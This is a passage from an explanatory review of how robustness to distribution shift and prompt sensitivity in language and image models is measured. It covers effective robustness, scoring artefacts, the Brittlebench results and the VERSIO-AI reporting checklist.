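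Shi and colleagues recommend the plane for comparing models trained on different data, and suggest using both the plane and the line when models share training data. The two methods sometimes rank the effective robustness of models with the same training data differently. For the LAION models on ImageNetV2, the rankings were negatively correlated (a Kendall's tau of −0.49).

### Reference curves for language models

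Training data also determine the reference curve for language models, according to Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Instead of accuracy they measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. Their curve predicts loss on benchmark answers from loss on general text:

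benchmark loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)ᵏ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model could reach on each kind of text, and K and k set the shape of the curve. The formula worked even for a model that never beat chance accuracy on a hard science test, so researchers can use loss to find a trend among models that are too weak to tell apart by accuracy.

The team then changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile, a large text collection, moved it slightly. Changing the model size, changing the training settings, or replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, had almost no effect.

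A curve fitted to models pretrained on one collection is therefore a poor reference for models pretrained on another, even if the models have the same design. But the models the team trained itself had only about 420 million parameters, and the study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning also moves the curve.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

A model's effective robustness also depends on how far its training has progressed. Andreassen and colleagues took image models that Google had pretrained on JFT, its internal collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. After each pass through the data, they measured effective robustness on ImageNetV2. It rose to a peak, then disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. Models that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

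ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell. The models were improving on shifted data, but their lead over ordinary models with the same ID accuracy was shrinking. Stopping training early would have given higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both ID and OOD data.

The surplus did not disappear under every shift. The same fine-tuned model had none left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

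At the peak, the models also made different mistakes from ordinary models. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, no ordinary model gave the correct label, but the best pretrained model got a tenth of these right. The researchers looked through these images and found no pattern. They suggest that varied pretraining data had changed which images are hard for the models.

Several attempts to preserve the surplus failed, including one that kept showing the model its pretraining images during fine-tuning. When a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet learned CIFAR-10 without those images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Including them kept accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1. In the 2022 journal version, Andreassen and colleagues cite later work that had more success by averaging the weights of a CLIP model from before and after fine-tuning.

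The mismatch that Shi and colleagues describe could partly explain the fading. Early in fine-tuning, the model's ImageNet score is low for its general ability because ImageNet is not yet its main training distribution. As fine-tuning makes ImageNet in-distribution, the score catches up and the surplus shrinks. Nobody has tested this explanation by fitting a plane at each stage of fine-tuning.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models on question answering

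In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to text. They evaluated more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID test was SQuAD, and the OOD tests were 15 other question-answering datasets, including ones with questions about news articles, Amazon reviews and medical papers. They fitted the reference line to fully fine-tuned models.

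Among fine-tuned models, size and network design made little difference to effective robustness. Two methods meant to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, left models on the line. FreeLB had raised scores on most of the datasets that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2023, but a model can stay on the line when its ID and OOD scores rise together.

Prompted models were clearly above the line, with or without solved examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning reduced this advantage. As the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the GPT models improved on SQuAD, but their effective robustness fell.

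Although the prompted models were above the line, they did not score higher on the OOD tests. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model prompted with examples, but their OOD scores were about the same. A team that cares only about the OOD datasets would have no reason to prefer the "more robust" model.

The surplus is also doubtful. SQuAD was in-distribution for the fine-tuned models because they had learned from its training set. A model prompted without examples had not learned from that set, so its SQuAD score may be low for the same reason that YFCC models score low on ImageNet. A second ID test, matched to the prompted models' pretraining data, might remove much of their advantage. Shi and colleagues leave language data to future work.

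Some datasets also departed from the average. On SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions, most prompted models had no advantage. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, scores rose slowly as SQuAD scores increased to about 70, and quickly after that. A line fitted only to the weaker models would have underestimated the stronger models' DROP scores and made those models look effectively robust.

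### A harder domain or a failure to transfer

A reference line needs many models. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, describe an alternative that needs only one model, if labelled data are available from both domains. The source domain supplies the training data and the target domain supplies the shifted test. The method uses two measures:

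source drop = score after training and testing on the source − score after training on the source and testing on the target

target drop = score after training and testing on the target − score after training on the source and testing on the target

The source drop is the usual robustness gap. The target drop shows how much the model loses by not having learned from the target domain. Subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between the two same-domain scores, which mostly reflects how hard each domain is:

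source drop = target drop + (source same-domain score − target same-domain score)

Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary domains. A model trained and tested on the same domain scores 90 on domain A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

| Training domain → test domain | Score | Source drop | Target drop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 75 | 15 | 5 | B is harder, and the model also transfers imperfectly |
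| A → C | 75 | 15 | −5 | C is harder, and training on A works better than training on C |
| C → A | 85 | −15 | 5 | The score rises, but training on A would have worked better |
| C → B | 85 | −15 | −5 | No sign of a problem |

The usual gap is 15 points for both the A-to-B and A-to-C shifts, although only the shift to B shows a failure to transfer. It also does not reveal the failure from C to A, because A is so easy that the score rises anyway.

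The team measured over 14,000 shifts with 21 models on seven tasks, including sentiment, entailment, question answering and summarising. They used everyday changes of topic, such as from book reviews to game reviews, and gave every domain within a task the same amount of training data. On most tasks, differences in difficulty explained most of the variation in the source drop. For fine-tuned entailment models, these differences explained 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% in the target drop. Studies that report only the source drop on a deliberately hard test set therefore tend to exaggerate a model's lack of robustness.

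Prompted models don't have a source domain in the sense that fine-tuned models do, so Calderon and colleagues treated the domain of the four solved examples in the prompt as the source. The table compares GPT-4 with the best fine-tuned model for each task. Each drop is the worst of the six shifts between three domains.

| Task | Model | Average score in the same domain | Average score across domains | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
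|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned | 95.5 | 91.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Entailment | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Entailment | Fine-tuned | 91.0 | 89.0 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Opinions on specific features | GPT-4 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 28.9 | 6.9 |
| Opinions on specific features | Fine-tuned | 74.4 | 47.2 | 35.3 | 32.4 |

The feature-level task requires a model to find each feature a review mentions and judge the writer's opinion of it. GPT-4 looks nearly as fragile as the fine-tuned model by source drop, but its target drop is much smaller. GPT-4's source drop therefore came mainly from one domain being hard for it whatever examples it saw, while the fine-tuned model had failed to transfer what it learned.

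The target drop requires labelled training data from the target domain, which a team facing a new kind of input often lacks. If the target's training set is small or badly labelled, the same-domain score will be low and a real failure to transfer may go unnoticed.

### Models whose training data are unknown

The plane requires knowing all the data each model was trained on, so outsiders can't use it for most instruction-tuned models. Other measurements are possible, but they support narrower claims.

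| Measurement | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on two named tests | The model scores 7 points lower on the second test | The model lost 7 points because the second test is OOD |
| Surplus over a reference line, calculated with several ID tests | The model is 6.3 points above the line with test A and level with it on test B | The model has an effective robustness of 6.3 points |
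| Source and target drops based on the examples in the prompt | Examples from another domain cost the model 2 points | The model copes with data unlike its training data |
| Scores on the same items before and after an edit | Typos lower accuracy by 4 points | The model has learned to handle typos it never saw |

A surplus that stays about the same across several very different ID tests is better evidence than a surplus measured against only one. But the model's training data may still resemble the OOD test more than they resemble any of the ID tests.

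Some recent papers claim more than such measurements can support. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more robust to altered inputs than base models, partly because they are consistently more accurate on those inputs. But this may only reflect higher accuracy overall. The paper also credits alignment and fine-tuning strategies for the robustness, although instruction tuning may have trained the models on the tasks in the test.

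*Task Contamination* (2023) shows how training on examples of a test's task could affect a comparison. It searched the instruction-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models built on LLaMA, for such examples. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, an entailment test, and Alpaca's contained none. On RTE, Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA, and Alpaca scored 3.1% higher. The 33 examples may not fully explain the gap, since the two models differed in other ways, but anyone comparing only the scores would not have known about them.

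With open-weight models, a team can reduce this difference by giving every model the same task training before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning all the models on the same task data made comparisons more consistent, but the results for reasoning tasks depended heavily on the choice of training set. The paper therefore proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

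Giving every model the same fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer, but it can also remove effective robustness, so the scores afterwards may not show how the original models would handle a distribution shift. A team that needs to know this should test the models both before and after fine-tuning.

To calculate effective robustness, a team needs models with public training data, such as OLMo 3. The team must still decide which stages of training the in-distribution tests should represent, because the web text used for pretraining is very different from the examples used for instruction tuning.

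## Separating changes in the model from changes in prompting and scoring

Even when two models' training data are known, their results may differ because researchers worded the prompts or graded the answers differently. One example is prompt sensitivity, the change in a model's answers or score when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. In 2023 it looked like a basic weakness of instruction-tuned models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) then argued that much of it came from the grading, but two studies from 2026 report sizeable drops in newer models.

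Some researchers measure prompt sensitivity by the spread between the best and worst prompt, or by the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts. Others check whether models keep the same ranking when the prompt changes, or count the questions on which a model gives the same answer with every prompt. These measures can give different results. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right with each of 12 prompts, but misses a different five each time. The standard deviation of its accuracy is zero, but its answers change on 60 questions.

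### Unfamiliar instructions in 2023

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) had 36 graduate students write 319 instructions for MMLU and for tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, and compared them with instructions the models had seen during tuning. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Drop |
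|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The average drop is 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives the figure as over five. On tasks with several categories, Alpaca 7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Most of the models lost less than a point on MMLU, probably because the students' instructions for it resembled the familiar ones. In a further test on seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one.

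Larger Flan-T5 models were no less sensitive to the prompt, at least up to 11 billion parameters. The next generation showed a similar pattern. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study in which the standard deviation across prompts was 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 15.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Sun and colleagues took the answer option to which a model assigned the highest probability, rather than having the model write out its answer. They report that this usually gave the same accuracy as exact matching, but both rules can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form.

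### The same models under two scoring rules

Hua and colleagues tested whether such rules exaggerate prompt sensitivity. They ran four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three closed models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three open-ended. For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels or the requested answer format but did not change the question.

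The older scoring rules depended on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the team compared option probabilities, which they could do only for the open models. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they counted the words a response shared with the reference answer. For MATH, a program extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct answer. Under the new rule, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored every task. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response matched the correct answer.

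Under the old rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points and average accuracy was 90%.

Rankings also became more consistent across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both.

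| Benchmark | Old scoring | Model judge, same four models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The paper's main figures for the first three benchmarks are higher, at 0.90 to 0.95, because they add the three closed models under the judge. They aren't comparable with the old scores, which cover only four models. Even the matched figures are crude, since swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On MATH, the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 under both rules, so a careful program can work as well as a judge.

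Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (a kappa of 0.92), though less so on NarrativeQA (0.67). Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge made little difference.

The human check supports the judge but weakens the conclusion that prompts hardly matter. By the students' grading, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA ones. On nearly half of the GPQA questions, a new template could change whether the answer was right, though these changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

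Hua and colleagues also scored two older models both ways. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it fell from 3.9 to 1.0 for the first Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scoring therefore caused much of the apparent fragility of these older models too. The team did not rescore Flan-T5, T0++ or Alpaca, so this does not overturn the 2023 result.

### How a scoring rule creates fragility

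One of the 12 templates includes an instruction to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:". Suppose the correct answer is B and a model would choose it with either template. After the first template, the model gives "I" a 97% probability of coming next, "A" 0.02% and "B" 0.01%. After the second, it gives "B" 90%. A program that compares only the probabilities of the option letters would mark the first answer as A. An instruction-tuned model can therefore lose points because it follows the instruction.

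In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes gave the labels tiny probabilities, mostly when the prompt had no clear instruction or list of labels. Accuracy tended to be higher when the labels had higher probabilities, with a correlation of up to 0.76.

Strict matching causes a similar problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, describe a mistake in their own study of small models. On ARC-Challenge, five models scored between 70.5% and 89.7% when they answered directly, but only 9.8% to 19.8% when asked to reason first. The scoring program had looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or of its last line. A more flexible rule applied to the same saved responses raised the scores to between 47.2% and 71.2%, so scoring explained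 most of the drop but not all of it.

A scoring fault can also affect only some models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that a placeholder in one benchmark's answer template led four of ten models to give invalid responses. All four gave valid responses once the placeholder was removed. In another case, a program took the first option letter in a model's explanation as the model's answer, which put its score 48 points away from those of its peers.

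Some drops persist even with better scoring. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) reports that asking models to reason lowered their scores on spatial puzzles by 5% to 9%, while switching between two rules for extracting answers changed scores by less than 1.2%.

Poor results can also come from the prompt itself. On multiple-choice tests, Pecher and colleagues found a spread of 20–30% across minimal prompts but only 2–3% across prompts with clear instructions. Clear instructions helped less reliably on text classification, and they did worse than minimal prompts on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on AG News and SST-2, a set of film reviews, for all five of their main models. They suggest that the separation may make it unclear whether to classify the text or continue it, but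 they didn't test this.

### Consistency and accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that consistency rises with accuracy. They required the same answer in all 24 configurations, which combined two prompt wordings, two or four solved examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. One noise setting replaced spaces with another character, such as a tab, and another added random text at both ends.

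Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. But average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDb, so much of this pattern comes from differences between hard and easy datasets. The pattern is less useful for predicting which of two models will be more consistent on the same dataset.

The chance baseline assumes that a model's errors in different configurations are independent. Under that assumption, a model with 97% accuracy has about a 48% chance (0.97²⁴) of being right in all 24 configurations, and a model with 80% accuracy has a 0.5% chance. Every model did much better than this, but the baseline is easy to beat because some questions are harder than others, and a model's errors will cluster on those whatever the prompt.

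High accuracy also limits how inconsistent a model's answers can be. If a model answers 100 questions under each of 24 configurations and is 99% accurate overall, 24 of its 2,400 answers are wrong, so its answers can vary on at most 24 questions.

The team found the same link in published results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, where performance and robustness correlated at 0.91 across datasets. But ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question changes, so a model that is wrong every time can look robust. On FinQA, one of its financial datasets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4% and had the highest robustness score of all the models.

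Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models because of the cost. They warn that the result may not hold for those models, for other tasks, or for very different model designs.

### Drops in newer and larger models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) did include closed models and made harsher changes. It tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points six of the models lost to the most damaging change of each kind.

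| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Typos, spacing and missing words | Characters added at both ends | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
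| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as the open models to typos and spacing, but far less than most of them to added characters. These two closed models are about a year old, so the results don't show how current frontier models would do.

The typos were heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of being altered by default. GPT-5 judged that 99.8% of a sample of altered questions kept the information needed to answer them, and human reviewers of a smaller sample mostly agreed. The typos therefore didn't make many questions unanswerable, but few users make this many typos.

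Scoring probably explains some of the losses. The scoring program accepted an answer only inside a special tag. When the prompt included solved examples, adding quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Most questions have four or five options, so guessing would score about 20% or more. A score of 10.7% suggests many answers were missing or in the wrong format.

Failed answer extraction probably doesn't explain all of the drops in score. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which they couldn't extract an answer. Typos, missing words and extra spaces still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points, or 2.4 when it reasoned first. In the main results, the same three changes lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable answers may not account for the whole difference, because the main results also gave all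 six benchmarks equal weight.

*Brittlebench* also has a measure for changes that cancel out in the average:

brittleness = average variance within questions / (average variance within questions + variance between questions)

Brittleness is 0 if a model always gets the same half of the questions right, and 1 if it gets every question right under half of the prompts and wrong under the others, although its accuracy is 50% in both cases. Brittleness was roughly 0.5 for most of the open models and over 0.25 for the closed ones. These scores also include random variation between runs, since the researchers ran each prompt only once.

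*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms or change sentence structure, such as from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and restructured sentences lowered it by 1.6. Larger models lost more points to synonyms on MMLU (the drop had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size). On SQuAD and AMEGA (a set of open-ended clinical questions), larger models tended to lose less.

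The MMLU trend looks different after adjusting for starting scores, because a small model that barely beats guessing has few points to lose. The last column below divides each model's loss by the number of points its original score was above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Original MMLU score (%) | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance performance lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
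| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16 |

By this measure, the larger models were no more fragile than the smaller ones, and some were less fragile. But Llama 3.3 70B looks more fragile than Gemma 3 4B if we count errors, because its errors rose by 47% after the change and Gemma's rose by only 13%.

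The loss was a similar share at every size, as one would expect if the synonyms had simply spoiled some of the questions. In one example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities". The prompt asked for technical terms to stay the same, but Kostić and colleagues report no human check that they did. Until someone checks a sample, we can't attribute the full 7.7-point loss to prompt sensitivity.

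### Whether the studies conflict

The four recent studies use the word "robust" for different things.

| Study | What changed | Scoring | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Instruction, option labels, answer format | Older rules and a model judge | Standard deviation of accuracy, rankings |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Prompt wording, solved examples, noise, temperature | Exact match | Same answer in all 24 configurations |
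| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, spacing, added text, paraphrases | Letter inside a tag | Largest drop, variance within questions |
| Kostić and colleagues | Synonyms, sentence structure | Each benchmark's usual metric | Change in score, rankings |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A model's average score can stay steady while many of its answers change, as happened with Gemma-2 on GPQA. Scores also depend on how the prompt is changed. Most models in *Brittlebench* lost about a point or less when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions, which fits the small effects Hua and colleagues found when they reworded instructions. The large drops came mainly from damaged text, added characters and synonyms.

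Task difficulty explains another part. Models were least consistent on GPQA in the 24-configuration study, and Gemma-2's correctness changed more often on GPQA than on the two easier multiple-choice tests. Averaging scores can hide these differences between benchmarks.

The results for added noise are harder to reconcile. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that noise had only a minor effect, but in *Brittlebench*, quotation marks around the prompt lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B, a model in both studies, by 6.7 points. The contrast is smaller than it looks because a small share of the variation can still be a noticeable change in score. On RewardBench, where models compare responses, noise accounted for 0.5% of the variation in correctness. Most of the variation is between easy and hard questions, so 0.5% still corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between noise settings.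 The rest of the difference could come from the type of noise, the answer format or the scoring.

GPT-5's 5.7-point loss on paraphrases also remains unexplained. It is far larger than Claude Opus 4.5's loss on the same questions, but its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Minimal reasoning or the answer tag might have contributed. Accuracy does not explain why the larger gpt-oss model was so much more consistent than the smaller one on BoolQ.

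Some sensitivity comes from the models themselves, so a better scoring program would not remove it. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studied questions about images and traced part of the effect of option labels to how models split text into tokens and to particular components inside the models.

The evidence supports Hua and colleagues on average scores when the rewording is clean and the scoring accepts any clear answer. It doesn't support the broader claim that prompt sensitivity is only an artefact, because individual answers to hard questions still change and badly typed text still took a few points off the scores of the best models tested.

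### Crossing models with scoring rules

To find out whether a newer model is really less sensitive, a team needs to test both the old and the new model under both the old and the new scoring:

1. Choose an anchor model from the original study's generation and a current model. Give both the same questions and at least ten prompts, including the original one.
2. Run one prompt several times without changing it. Any variation in these answers is random and sets a minimum for the other comparisons.
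3. Save the full responses and, where possible, the option probabilities.
4. Score everything with the original rule and with a rule that accepts a correct answer in any form.
5. Have people grade a random sample of responses from every prompt, plus extra cases where the two rules disagree.
6. Report average accuracy, its spread across prompts, and the share of questions on which correctness changed.

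The following invented results give the spread between the best and worst prompt, in points.

| | Old scoring | New scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 8 |
| New model | 12 | 6 |

In the full table, changing the scoring alone reduces the old model's spread by 22 points, from 30 to 8. Switching to the new model under the new scoring reduces the spread by only 2 more. A team that tested only the new model with the new scoring would compare its spread of 6 points with the published 30 and report an improvement of 24, most of which came from the scoring.

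Under the old scoring, however, the new model's spread is 18 points smaller, mostly because it keeps to the expected answer format. This helps anyone whose software has to read the answers, but it doesn't mean the model handles reworded questions much better.

If the original prompts gave no clear instruction, the team should also write a clear version and run both models on it. Otherwise the new model may look better only because it guesses the task more easily. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that most studies compare different models instead of the same model before and after fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning on prompt sensitivity is unclear.

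A model judge needs its own check, because its verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions under two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. The risk is probably lower in studies like the one by Hua and colleagues, where the judge checks answers against a key, because that is easier than choosing the better of two responses. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge's verdict can also change when the prompt stays the same, so the team should repeat some judgments with the same prompt before attributing a changed verdict to the wording.

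If the original researchers saved their full responses, a team can rescore them even if the developer has since withdrawn the model.

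## Reporting a result and deciding when to rerun it

A later team can rescore saved answers, or repeat a test on a newer model, only if the original team recorded what it ran. Readers need the same details to judge how far a result generalizes. If a paper reports only that "ChatGPT" scored 7 points lower with typos, readers cannot tell which model was tested, whether reasoning was turned on, or whether the current version is likely to do the same.

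### The 13 items of VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test an existing language model on an applied task. The table shortens the 13 items of version 1.2 and applies each to robustness.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact model identifier | One product name can cover several models |
| 2 | Provider and access method | Providers may run the same model differently |
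| 3 | Dates of the tests | A company can change the model behind a name |
| 4 | Tier within the model family, and why the authors chose it | A stronger sibling may not share the failure |
| 5 | Whether the claim concerns frontier models, deployed models or one tier | This sets which models the conclusion covers |
| 6 | Comparison model or people, with versions | A drop means little without a comparison |
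| 7 | Reasoning on or off | The setting can change the size of the drop |
| 8 | Reasoning effort or budget | The same |
| 9 | Tools and retrieval | A model with web access may find the test answers |
| 10 | Surrounding software and number of turns | Software may retry or correct an answer before scoring |
| 11 | Prompting strategy | Solved examples may come from the shifted data |
| 12 | Sampling settings and runs per item | Random variation can look like instability |
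| 13 | Whether the conclusion matches the evidence, with suitable caveats | One model's failure is not every model's |

Item 2 matters even for open-weight models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments), warns that providers may run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. It recommends checking a few results against published scores before the main run.

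Some services also pass certain requests to another model. Iacono notes that Anthropic could route Claude Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8 if they triggered its safeguards. This is especially a risk for robustness tests, because strange characters or adversarial text might trigger safeguards more often than the original questions do. Scores on the original and altered questions would then come partly from different models. A team should therefore count refusals and known reroutings separately for each condition.

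Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks item 1, item 5 or, where it applies, item 7. They estimate that reporting these items would take about two sentences. Under item 5, a study of gpt-5.4-mini could describe its results as evidence about deployed models, but not about the frontier. A separate specification for the same checklist bases rejection on items 1 and 3 instead. Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules.

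For robustness studies of closed models, the minimum should include the test date (item 3), because it may be the only clue to which version was tested. The date matters less for downloaded weights. VERSIO-AI is still a proposal open for comment, and Gringras and Salahshoor expect items 5 and 12 in particular to change.

### What a robustness study has to add

None of the 13 items asks for the scoring rule or the training data. REFINE, a checklist for medical studies of language models, does include the model's release date and its training or knowledge cutoff. A robustness study needs more than these dates:

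- The in-distribution (ID) test set, with the reason it counts as ID for each model. If a model's training data are secret, it is more accurate to call this set the comparison test.
- The type and strength of the shift, the code that produced it if it is artificial, and evidence that people can still answer the altered items.
- What is known of the training data, including the results of any search for test items. "Unknown" is a useful entry.
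- The reference line, if the paper reports effective robustness: the models behind it, its slope and intercept, and the range of ID scores it covers.
- The scoring code, any judge model and its instructions, and the share of unreadable answers in each condition.
- The result for every item in every condition, so that others can make paired comparisons.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the data and reporting results only on another, with 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test as a starting point. In a robustness study, separate items are not enough if both parts contain the same shift. If a team rewrites its prompt until the model handles misspelled messages, it has adapted the prompt to misspellings. The team should tune on unaltered items or state that it used altered ones.

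Full disclosure can also do harm, because published test items may end up in training data and published attacks may help attackers. ISED's Canadian guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, allows evaluators to withhold sensitive details for such reasons. A team can keep some items private and still publish its settings, scoring code and item-level results.

### How often the details are missing

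The table gives the percentage of papers that reported each of these details in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit and in one they cite by Ko and colleagues (2025). Ko and colleagues audited 159 papers on medical language models in leading journals. The first column covers only papers with accessible full text and, for reasoning and tools, only models that have those features.

| Detail | Gringras and Salahshoor | Ko and colleagues |
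|---|---|---|
| Model version | not given | 96.9 |
| Date of the test | 18.4 | 50.9 |
| Reasoning on or off | 21.2 | not given |
| Tools (first column) or web access (second) | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Prompting strategy (first column) or exact prompt (second) | 71.9 | 49.1 |
| Handling of randomness | not given | 15.1 |
| Training data cutoff | not given | 54.1 |

Even the 96.9% reporting rate for model version may overstate how precisely the field identifies its models, because a version can be as vague as "GPT-4o". Iacono found a dated snapshot or something equally precise in only seven of the 40 studies he examined.

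Abstracts include even less of this information. Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models gave the reasoning setting. The share of full texts that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% for 2023 to 3.0% for 2026, but the reporting of dates did not clearly improve. Full text was available for only a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education overrepresented, so the rates for robustness papers could be quite different.

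### Claims about "AI" in general

A class-level claim is a statement about "AI" or "language models" in general that rests on tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit make one, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%.

This figure includes a correction for labelling errors. The language model that read the abstracts labelled about 42% of them as class-level. Comparison with human labels showed that it missed about a quarter of the class-level abstracts and wrongly included about 5% of the others. A simple correction for both errors gives nearly the published figure:

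corrected share = (0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53

The result is 50.2% with one human coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's. The trend is clearer, with the class-level share among 222 human-labeled papers rising from 42.4% for 2022–2024 to 59.9% for 2025–2026.

A class-level claim isn't necessarily wrong. The audit counts a conclusion drawn from many frontier models the same way as one drawn from a single cheap model, but only the second is clearly an overreach.

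Take an invented paper about sorting customer-support messages, with this sentence in its abstract:

> Large language models remain brittle to spelling mistakes.

The team tested only one model, so the sentence should read more like this:

> In November 2026, Model A (version 2026-10-05, developer's API, reasoning and tools off) correctly sorted 94% of 1,000 support messages, and 86% after we misspelled one word in five.

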